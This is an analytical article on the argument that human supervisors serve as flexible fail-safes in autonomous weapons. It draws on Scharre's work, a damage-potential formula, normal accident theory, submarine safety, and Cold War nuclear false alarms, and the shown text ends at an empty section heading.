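# Humans as a flexible fail-safe in weapon systems

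## What a fail-safe is and why people are said to be one

The idea that people act as a flexible fail-safe in weapon systems comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Armed forces have had weapons with some of this ability for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot air-defence missile, and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which fly over an area in search of an enemy radar and attack it. Most of the public argument about such weapons is about whether their use is legal or moral, while the fail-safe argument is about safety. According to this argument, the people who operate or supervise a weapon can notice and stop a failure that nobody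 planned for, and a weapon without such people lacks a vital safeguard even if it makes fewer mistakes under ordinary conditions.

### Limiting harm and preventing failure

A fail-safe is a feature that limits the harm once a system has begun to fail. Suppose a self-driving car is moving slowly through a town with an attentive person at the wheel. Its sensors and software are meant to prevent failure by keeping it off the pavement. If they fail, the car may well hit someone before the person reacts, but the brake pedal lets the person stop the car before it hits more pedestrians.

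The example comes from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the fullest statement of the argument. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, wrote it at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He points out that a person in charge of an automated system often learns of a failure only after it has happened. That person cannot guarantee against accidents, but can keep one accident from becoming a series.

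Some fail-safes work without a person. A nuclear reactor can "scram", dropping control rods into its core when something goes wrong. Scharre mentions this in a footnote and adds that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed the limits of automatic safeties. He also concedes that a person is a fail-safe in a looser sense than a control rod is. When an airline pilot takes over from a failed autopilot, the aircraft is not yet safe, because the pilot still has to fly it. The rods put the reactor into a state that its designers chose in advance, whereas a person has to work out what the safe state is and then get the machine there. This is slower and less certain, but it is also why a person is called a "flexible" fail-safe, since they may respond to a condition that no designer anticipated.

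### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How much harm a person can cut off depends on how closely the machine's work is tied to that person's decisions. Scharre uses three terms that are standard in the field:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon stops and waits for a person's approval before each attack. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases, finds and tracks each round by itself, but an operator checks the target and presses the button.
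- **Human on the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. At least 30 countries have air and missile defences with a mode of this kind, for attacks that come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
- **Human out of the loop:** no person can watch or stop the weapon in time. The Harpy, once launched, is an example.

An autonomous weapon, as defined above, is one with a person on the loop or out of it.

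A device is on the loop only if a person can intervene in time. A household thermostat is out of the loop while its owner is away, but if the owner can check and reset it by phone, it is on the loop for as long as the owner is looking. Scharre also imagines an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, with a steering wheel in reach, and calls this "merely the illusion of control". So a weapon that its manual describes as on the loop may be out of the loop in practice.

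The three terms also don't specify how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine is one of the simplest weapons, yet nobody approves or supervises its explosion.

### Three jobs, and a church in Serbia

Scharre separates three roles that people play in the use of weapons. As *essential operator*, a person does something the weapon needs to work properly, such as steering it. As *moral agent*, a person judges whether the attack is justified, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As *fail-safe*, a person can change or halt the weapon's operation if the weapon begins to fail, or if circumstances change and the attack is no longer appropriate.

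He illustrates this with an attack during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E fighters went after a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. They carried the AGM-130, a weapon with a 2,000-pound warhead that an officer aboard the aircraft steers remotely, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. One crew launched at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew, who had not yet found any radar, saw what looked like a tower. Then one of them said it was a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer called out "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. The timings come from *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015).

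Mike Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel, and other airmen later reviewed the tape to find out whether a radar had been there. They could not positively identify one, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

Scharre reads the crew as filling all three roles at once: they steered the weapon, judged that the target was not worth hitting a church, and called off an attack that no longer matched what they had expected. This seems right, but the case is a slightly odd example of a fail-safe, because nothing in Pietrucha's account suggests that the missile malfunctioned. It was going where its crew had sent it, and either the coordinates were wrong or the radar had moved (the reviewers themselves wondered whether their own command had made a mistake). The crew caught a bad instruction, which is good evidence that people can depart from an instruction when it makes no sense given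 what they see. The case provides little evidence about whether people catch a weapon that is malfunctioning.

The crew were already watching the picture because they were steering the weapon. Someone who was only monitoring it might not have seen the church in nine seconds. Scharre believes that steering and acting as a fail-safe can be separated. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, but a crew with a view of the target and a radio link to the bomb could still abort it. Airline pilots already work largely as fail-safes while automation does the flying. These examples show that systems can be designed to separate the two roles, but we would need evidence about operators to know how well people perform when they no longer steer.

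Pietrucha's purpose matters here, because he was arguing that fighters need aircrew on board. He reports successes but gives no count of attacks in which a crew failed to notice anything wrong. Two weeks later, on a mission he led, his flight of four aircraft saw a church in the crosshairs and ditched their weapons. Another flight in the same strike saw a private car and a busload of nuns and took their weapons home. He credits the review of the first tape for the crews' alertness. Scharre agrees that this judgement is valuable, but he replied in War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* that a 15-kilobyte still image is enough to recognise that church, so the person making the decision could sit somewhere else, given a working link.

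### The argument step by step

Written out as numbered steps, with the sections that test each one, the argument goes like this:

1. Complex weapons will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. (See *How the time before a fault is stopped determines the damage*.)
2. Machines cannot step outside their instructions when the instructions no longer fit. (See *Whether a machine can supply the flexible judgement*.)
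3. People can. (See *How a person recognises an error the machine cannot* and *Why operators often fail to catch the error*.)
4. A person who is able to intervene therefore limits the harm. (See *Why operators often fail to catch the error* and *When there is no time or no link for a person to intervene*.)
5. Removing the person removes that limit. (See *Automatic limits that stop a weapon without waiting for a person* and *Combining fast machine action with human review*.)

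Step 1 is the hardest to dispute. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of software, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even a rate of 0.1 per thousand would leave about 2,000 errors. Conditions in the world can also make a program fail without any part of it breaking. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

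Step 2, as first stated, has held up less well. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, called machine intelligence "brittle", meaning that it often beats people at narrow tasks but fails badly outside the conditions its makers planned for. He said this would hold barring major advances in new computing methods such as neural networks, which have since advanced enormously. ARI therefore restates the step for machines that learn from data. Aegis and Patriot follow written rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given shot. A learned system has no such list of rules, and ARI argues that in surroundings unlike its training data it will give confident wrong answers without warning. This claim needs different evidence from the original one, which was that a machine only does what its programmers wrote.

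Step 4 depends on the unstated assumption that the person can notice the fault, judge it correctly and act before the damage is done. ARI itself holds that on-the-loop supervision tends to become rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, which is hard to reconcile with step 4 unless the way the supervision works also changes. Step 5 depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else, such as an automatic cut-off, could supply the same limit.

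### Where the argument came from

The argument developed over about a year. Scharre cites a related analysis of catastrophic accidents that John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research presented in October 2014. Scharre's essay on brittleness followed in March 2015. A month later, he combined these ideas in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One, using two cases: the Patriot system's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003 and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. He reasoned that testers can harden a system only against risks they know about, so some failures will always occur, and the greater challenge is to make systems fail safely. He proposed "human circuit breakers", people who halt an autonomous system when it begins to go wrong. The 2016 report added the three roles and a chapter on the human fail-safe.

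The idea then moved into legal scholarship. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) tried to define what "meaningful human control" over weapons should require, because diplomats liked the phrase but nobody had given it a precise meaning. It argues that human control must provide a fail-safe mechanism that keeps a malfunction from ending in an attack on protected people. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) assigns this function to a person, the "fail-safe actor", and cites Scharre for the role. It suggests calling the requirement the "Petrov condition", after the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, and includes it in a scheme of graded levels of control.

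Scharre expects the person to limit the damage from any failure, including attacks on friendly forces and accidental escalation. Amoroso and Tamburrini later apply the idea to a narrower set of harms, attacks that would break the laws of war, but they expect more of the person, who is supposed to help prevent those attacks. Scharre said that people often cannot prevent a failure, so a law that requires prevention holds operators to a standard that he never claimed they could meet.

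Deveraux (2026) argues that the US Department of War must not fixate on what an operator can or cannot do once an autonomous weapon is active, and should instead define appropriate human judgement across the whole process of an attack. Much human control does happen before launch, when a commander decides where and when to use a weapon. But judgement at that stage can cover only the failures that somebody has thought of, and the fail-safe argument is about the others (step 1).

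### What the argument leaves aside

Legal objections to autonomous weapons are about whether a machine can obey the laws of war, objections from dignity about whether it should decide that someone dies, and objections from responsibility about who is accountable for the death. The fail-safe argument would hold even if all of these objections had good answers. Scharre assumes a weapon that can carry out lawful attacks under most conditions, and asks what happens when it goes wrong.

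His argument does not depend on people being better on average either. In Defense One he supposes a weapon that performs perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time, and self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 per cent but cause the remaining deaths in situations a human driver could easily have handled. Taken at face value, the car example weakens his case, since most people would accept that trade. Safety favours keeping a person only if the rare failures are large as well as avoidable. Suppose an autonomous weapon fails a tenth as often as one with a person in the loop. It does more harm overall only if its average failure is more than ten times as bad. That depends on its damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before someone or something stops it.

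## How the time before a fault is stopped determines the damage

### A formula for damage potential

Scharre lists what damage potential depends on: how destructive the weapon's task is in its surroundings, how long a fault runs before someone corrects it, how fast the weapon attacks, how many shots it carries and how far it can reach. He doesn't turn the list into an equation, but most of it fits into a short one. A weapon that has begun attacking the wrong things carries on until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, so:

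wrong attacks per weapon = the smaller of M and r × d

Here M is the number of shots the weapon carries, r is its rate of fire, and d is the delay before someone or something stops it. To get the total damage, multiply by the harm per attack (h) and by the number of weapons that share the fault (N):

damage = N × h × min(M, r × d)

Suppose an air-defence battery carries 20 missiles and fires one every 3 seconds, and a software fault makes it treat friendly aircraft as hostile. A supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice the fault and switch the battery off, by which time it has fired 5 missiles. With no supervisor, it fires all 20 in a minute. If the same fault strikes ten batteries at once, they fire 50 missiles in total if each has a supervisor and 200 if none does.

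The number of wrong shots a supervisor prevents depends heavily on the delay. Every extra 3 seconds means another ten wrong shots across the ten batteries, and a supervisor who needs a full minute prevents none. The example also assumes a supervisor for each battery. If one officer had to shut down all ten in turn, at 15 seconds each, the first three would fire 5, 10 and 15 missiles and the other seven would empty their launchers, for a total of 170. But if one battery failed an hour before the others met the same conditions, a phone call after its first 5 shots could prevent wrong shots by the other nine.

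The equation leaves out the weapon's reach, which determines how many wrong targets the weapon can find. It assumes the worst case, in which there is always another wrong target within reach.

### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software to find enemy radars. Two exist: the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, and the Harpy. The other two were hypothetical drones when he wrote in 2016. He supposes that the software in each mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

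| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Most wrong attacks from one launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | To attack a particular known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy loitering munition | To attack radars somewhere in an area | Over 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Drone that asks permission | To approve each target the drone reports | Hours | 1 for each mistaken approval |
| Drone that does not ask | To send the drone to an area | 8 to 24 hours | Every missile it carries |

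The HARM and the Harpy each destroy themselves in a single attack, so the formula gives the same result for both. Scharre still rates the Harpy's damage potential higher, because a long search over a wide area gives it more chances to come across the wrong radar. Those extra chances make a wrong attack more likely, but they don't increase the damage it would do.

The damage does differ when a unit launches several weapons. Suppose it launches one every five minutes and learns of the fault only when the first one hits something. A HARM hits before the next launch is due, so the unit can stop after one wrong attack. A Harpy might not strike for two and a half hours, and by then about 30 others would be in the air, possibly with no way to recall them.

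Before each shot by the drone that needs permission to fire, the controller sees an image of the target and its surroundings. One missile may still go astray, but the controller can refuse the next. The drone that can fire without permission could keep firing at sites hundreds of miles apart until it ran out of missiles.

The people launching these weapons also know different amounts about the target. Someone firing a HARM can consider whether the particular radar stands among houses, while someone launching a Harpy or the fully autonomous drone can judge only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general.

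A commander could send a drone on patrol before any fighting has started if it can return to base. Nobody would do that with a Harpy, since launching one amounts to a decision to attack. A fully autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when nobody had meant to open fire. The harm from that one attack could be a war, even though every part of the drone had worked. So h in the formula depends on when the attack happens as well as on the size of the warhead.

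### Why nobody can list the failures in advance

The claim that complex weapons will sometimes fail in unforeseen ways rests largely on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. A tightly coupled system has "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as Perrow puts it in a passage quoted in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). People usually have time to sort out the surprises in a complex system if it is loosely coupled, but if it is tightly coupled, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable over a long enough period, however rare.

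His main example, which Scharre retells, is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The control rods then dropped into the reactor and stopped the chain reaction, but the core was still giving off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

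All of this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. According to UNIDIR, they disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could behave.

In the formula, complexity lengthens the delay because people take longer to work out what is wrong, and tight coupling increases the harm done each second. At Three Mile Island the delay was very long and the clean-up cost about $1 billion, but nobody died. If operators were as confused by a fault in a weapon firing every 3 seconds, they would have far less time to stop it before it did serious harm.

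A weapon is easier to make safe than a reactor. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so the operators at Three Mile Island had to find the right valve. A crew whose battery is shooting at friendly aircraft doesn't need to know why. They only need to stop it firing, unless they are under attack and need the battery to defend themselves.

Requiring a person to approve each shot loosens the system's coupling. Scharre describes the C-RAM operator as a buffer between one attack and the next. If the first shot hits an ally, the crew may take a minute or an hour to realise it, but the weapon fires again only if they approve another shot. The damage is therefore limited to the wrong shots they approve before they realise, however long that takes.

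UNIDIR uses the same theory to question the value of adding people. A backup makes a system harder to understand and adds a part that can interact with the others in unplanned ways. People may also take more risks when they believe a backup will catch their mistakes. UNIDIR applies this argument to a person in the loop, and concludes that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent accidents with autonomous weapons. This does not contradict Scharre, who claims only that people limit accidents. But adding a person could make failures more frequent even if it made each one smaller.

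Normal accident theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually, but not how often. It is consistent with a weapon that fails once a week and with one that fails once in a thousand years, a difference that would matter to any military.

### Small error rates and shared faults

Officials who know a weapon's error rate can still underestimate its danger, because the rate applies to each encounter and a campaign may contain a great many encounters. Scharre imagines officials who learn that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces and reasonably conclude that it is safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US deployed 60 Patriot batteries while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries in the millions. At 1 in 10,000, a million encounters would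 produce about a hundred attacks on friendly forces.

Testing can't easily rule this out. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about three million to be as confident that it is below one in a million. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, including whatever the enemy does to confuse it.

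A hundred errors in one night would be worse than a hundred spread over a long campaign, when commanders could investigate the first few and fix the cause. Identical software makes it more likely that the errors will come together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several units or safeguards at once. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. When an earthquake cut the power, the reactors shut down correctly and backup generators started. The tsunami that followed was over 40 feet high. It overtopped the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. The backups helped very little because almost all of them were vulnerable to the same wave.

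Copies of a program share the same vulnerabilities, as the eight F-22s did at the International Date Line. People, by contrast, "tend to be idiosyncratic", Scharre writes. One person's mistake can kill many, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten batteries has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong during a campaign. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten go wrong is 1 in 100 billion billion. If the only cause is a shared fault that affects all of them, the chance is 1 in 100.

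Both cases average one-tenth of a failed battery per campaign, so sharing a fault doesn't by itself increase the expected damage. It concentrates the damage in one event. Scharre needs a reason to think this is worse, and there are at least two. Nobody can learn from the first failure before the rest occur, and losing a large part of an air force in an hour can decide a battle in a way that scattered losses would not. An enemy who finds the fault can also choose when to trigger it.

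People are not fully independent either. Crews who learn from the same manual, look at the same display and receive the same bad intelligence may well make the same mistake. Militaries deliberately train crews to respond more alike, and some safety theorists count this uniformity as a strength. So human variety gives some protection against mass failure, but probably less than Scharre suggests. How much less depends on how often separate crews reach different conclusions from the same false information.

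### When a safer machine does less harm overall

The most serious objection is that focusing on the size of failures may lead armed forces to reject a weapon that would save lives. Such a weapon might save lives because it fails very rarely, or because it stops attacks that a person would be too slow to stop.

Brian Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy for the Joint Staff, makes a version of this case in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). He says the possible advantages of autonomy include greater safety and reliability, faster reactions and the ability to keep working when communications are poor. He expects safety reviews to control the risk. Under the process he describes, the office that wants a new weapon must first weigh its hazards against its benefits, and an initial safety assessment should be complete before engineering development begins.

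His article explains how autonomy could be safer, but it gives no failure rates to show that it is. He also accepts that operational risk rises with complexity, and he calls for fail-safes.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on three quantities for each design: the probability of a failure during a campaign (p), the damage if one happens (D, from the formula above), and the losses from reacting too slowly (L). The weapon without a person does less harm overall if:

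p × D + L without a person < p × D + L with a person

If both designs react equally fast, L drops out. In the example of the ten batteries, a shared fault causes 200 wrong shots without supervisors and 50 with them, so the unsupervised batteries would have to fail less than a quarter as often to cause fewer wrong shots overall. If the crews had to approve every shot, and each crew approved one wrong shot before noticing the fault, the total would be 10, and the unsupervised batteries would have to fail less than a twentieth as often.

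Slow reactions can reverse this result. Suppose the shared fault appears in one campaign in 100, whichever design is in use. The unsupervised batteries then fire an average of 2 wrong shots per campaign, and the batteries that wait for approval fire an average of 0.1. If each wrong shot kills one person, waiting saves 1.9 lives per campaign. Now suppose that waiting sometimes lets through an enemy missile that kills 20 people. If that happens in more than about one campaign in ten, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a small loss of speed can cancel a large reduction in the damage from faults.

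The answer therefore depends on the weapon. L can be very large against a mass of incoming missiles, and Scharre accepts that automatic defences make sense in that case. He is much more doubtful about autonomous weapons aimed at people, since soldiers on foot move so slowly that a defender loses almost nothing by waiting for approval. He also finds the need for autonomous weapons unclear in attacks on targets that nobody has chosen in advance.

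Officials are more likely to get p wrong than any other quantity. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably much closer. An error of that size in p would outweigh any of the ratios above. A commander may also reasonably refuse to go by averages if one possible outcome is the loss of a whole force.

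### Can an organisation make failure rare enough?

Some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews are common examples. They expect failure, study near misses and train constantly. If a military could run autonomous weapons this way, p might become so small that the size of a failure would hardly matter.

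The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best military evidence for this view. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), Sullivan, whose command set the programme's technical requirements, explained the probable cause to a congressional committee. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14 per cent below standard. At that rate, the whole boat would have had more than 400 bad joints. One or more of them probably burst. In the kind of accident Perrow later described, salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes needed to blow the water out of the ballast tanks.

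Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by 2026, but it has lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The US military's media service confirmed in April 2026 that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine (DVIDS, 2026). The record is remarkable, but the comparison overstates the effect of SUBSAFE because the early boats were much more primitive.

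Sullivan told the committee that the evidence on the loss of the *Scorpion* pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. But NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, says the submarine sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, certification might have made a difference.

SUBSAFE achieves this partly by covering only the parts that keep water out and the parts that bring a flooded submarine back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, the reactor and the weapons. For every part SUBSAFE covers, workers must produce signed records of what they did and how they tested it, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Technical experts, programme managers and safety auditors work in separate organisations, so a manager worried about the schedule cannot waive a standard alone.

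Even so, standards slipped. Sullivan said that reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and that people were starting to treat requirements as goals. In a later lecture, reported in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019), he said that after a couple of generations, the people in charge have no memory of the disaster that produced the rules.

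Records can also be false. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes a foundry that was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. Over 30 years, many of its castings failed their laboratory tests, and its director of metallurgy hid the failures by falsifying results for more than 240 productions of steel (Department of Energy, 2022). The Navy lost no certified submarine in that time. The design may have been strong enough to tolerate weak steel, or the submarines may never have met conditions that would make the weak castings fail. An autonomous weapon might also go for years without meeting the conditions that trigger a hidden fault.

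Scharre doubts that the model would transfer to autonomous weapons, because he thinks it effectively impossible to hold every user in many countries to the same standard. The submarine force is a small and unusual community within one navy, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Nuclear weapons get more protection than almost anything else a military owns, yet in 2007 the crew of an American B-52 bomber unknowingly flew six of them between two bases.

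A weapon's software is also harder to inspect than a pipe joint. An engineer can test the joint with ultrasound and sign for the result, but UNIDIR noted in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave. The software also has to withstand an enemy who looks for its weakest point, while the joint only has to withstand the sea. And because safety competes with other aims in war, a commander may prefer radio silence to being able to switch a weapon off.

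SUBSAFE's record is also weaker evidence for relying on prevention than it seems. *Thresher* sank because a joint probably failed and then the system for returning to the surface failed too. The Navy responded by certifying both joints and surfacing systems, so a submarine that starts to flood despite inspections still has a way to recover.

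## How a person recognises an error the machine cannot

According to the fail-safe argument, people can disregard their instructions when those instructions stop making sense. The best-known evidence comes from military centres that watch for nuclear attacks, where computers have several times reported missiles that did not exist and people have had to decide whether to believe the reports.

Someone in that position can do up to five things:

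1. Compare the machine's report with facts the machine has no data on, such as how the enemy is likely to fight.
2. Ask whether the report makes sense.
3. Look for a second source that does not depend on the first.
4. Think of another explanation for what the machine is reporting.
5. Decline to do what the procedure says comes next.

Some of these checks need a person more than others do. A manual or program can easily require confirmation from a second sensor before anyone acts, but defining in advance what counts as making sense is much harder.

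### Petrov's night

On the night of 25 to 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering someone else's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet satellites that detected missile launches. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the system reported that five American Minuteman missiles were on their way.

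*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study by the London think tank Chatham House of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, says that Petrov then checked the system, which kept confirming the launches. Protocol required him to report the warning to his superiors immediately, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

Petrov had knowledge that the computer lacked. Soviet doctrine was that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so the computer's report of five made little sense. A country that opened a nuclear war with so few would leave its enemy free to reply with thousands of warheads. The detection system was also new, and according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov did not entirely trust it.

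The strength of this reasoning depends almost entirely on what Petrov believed about American plans, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the alarm alone had left him thinking that an attack and a malfunction were equally likely. Suppose also that half of all malfunctions would show so few missiles. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, then by Bayes' rule a malfunction is 50 times as likely as an attack. If one real attack in four would begin that way, a malfunction is only twice as likely.

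He also had two observations that look like independent checks on the warning. The system could not pick out the missiles' exhaust trails, and ground radars had detected nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it seems, because a radar can see a missile only after the missile climbs above the horizon. Petrov decided after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), and by then the radars probably could not yet have seen real missiles. Lewis and colleagues say that another 15 to 20 minutes passed before it became clear that he was right.

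Petrov had only a general alternative explanation, that the system was faulty. The specific cause emerged later. Petrov explained that with a satellite in a certain position and the atmosphere in a certain state, American territory could reflect the sun like a mirror. Scharre describes the cause as sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. Lewis and colleagues write that he reported a false alarm, while WGBH says he recorded a system malfunction instead of alerting the chain of command. The difference matters because his superiors could only have disagreed with his judgement if he had reported it to them.

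Petrov's own explanations also varied. He often stressed instinct over logic, and WGBH quotes him as saying "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." An officer moved mainly by that thought would have suppressed a real warning too. He gave all these explanations years later, when he knew he had been right, so nobody can tell how much each reason influenced him that night.

### What would have happened if he had reported an attack

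Petrov believed his superiors would have accepted his word. "Nobody would have said a word against it," he told BBC News, according to a press account held by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Scharre is more cautious and says the outcome can only be surmised.

Someone else might well have stopped the process. Lewis and colleagues point out that a more senior officer might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. They also cite General Valery Yarynich, a former head of nuclear command and control on the Soviet General Staff, who said such alarms were frequent because the technology was unreliable. Generals who had seen several false alarms might well have doubted another. But they would have had only a few minutes, and some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that autumn.

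In an earlier case, a false warning went up the chain without starting a war. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two phone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. In November 1962, after his arrest, the signal reached both his British and his American handlers. Gervase Cowell of MI6 judged that the Soviets had broken the code and told nobody in London. The CIA officer passed the warning on, and his superiors made further checks. As a result, the Soviets expelled an American diplomat from Moscow.

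The two handlers reacted differently to the same false signal, which supports Scharre's claim that people don't all make the same mistake at once. But the officer who followed procedure did no great harm, because there were more people above him. Petrov stopped a false report, but it is unknown whether he also prevented a war.

Petrov's case is also better evidence for keeping a person in the loop than for putting one on the loop. No missile would have launched while he hesitated. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon that is already firing has to come to the same doubt and then stop the weapon, which keeps firing while they hesitate.

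### A false attack that looked real

Unlike Petrov's alarm, which looked odd, the one American officers saw on 9 November 1979 looked like a real attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern on their screens as the unmistakable signature of an all-out Soviet strike. It appeared at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, at the Pentagon, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

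The warning looked like a real attack because it came from a simulation of one. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), output from test software somehow crossed into the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the fault. In the usual version, which Lewis and colleagues repeat, someone had left an exercise tape in the system. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of funds. In response to the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

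A second source exposed this error, which officers could not have found by asking whether the report made sense. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, while radars track the missile itself, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither showed any sign of an attack, and officers cancelled the alert. Comparing sources was part of the system's design, so nobody had to disobey an order or trust a feeling.

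It is unclear how long the officers believed the warning. NORAD later told Senator Gary Hart that its staff had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start, an account it had an obvious interest in giving. According to a later National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Senator Charles Percy was at NORAD headquarters that day and remembered panic there.

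One story from this period shows how easily someone can mistake a repeated message for a second source. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant rang to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, but he asked for confirmation before calling the president. The assistant rang back and said there were 2,200 missiles. The same fault had produced both reports, but the second seemed to confirm the first, and Brzezinski prepared to call Carter. A minute before he meant to do so, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

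The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director who heard it from Brzezinski. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, but Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980, so the story's details may be unreliable.

### A worn-out chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.

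*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists three observations that persuaded the command posts within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The last two observations came from asking whether the data made sense, a check that worked very well in this case.

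The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Some of the military response continued for a time after people recognised the error. A Pentagon duty officer called a formal threat conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference also prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat.

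### A real rocket and a lost letter

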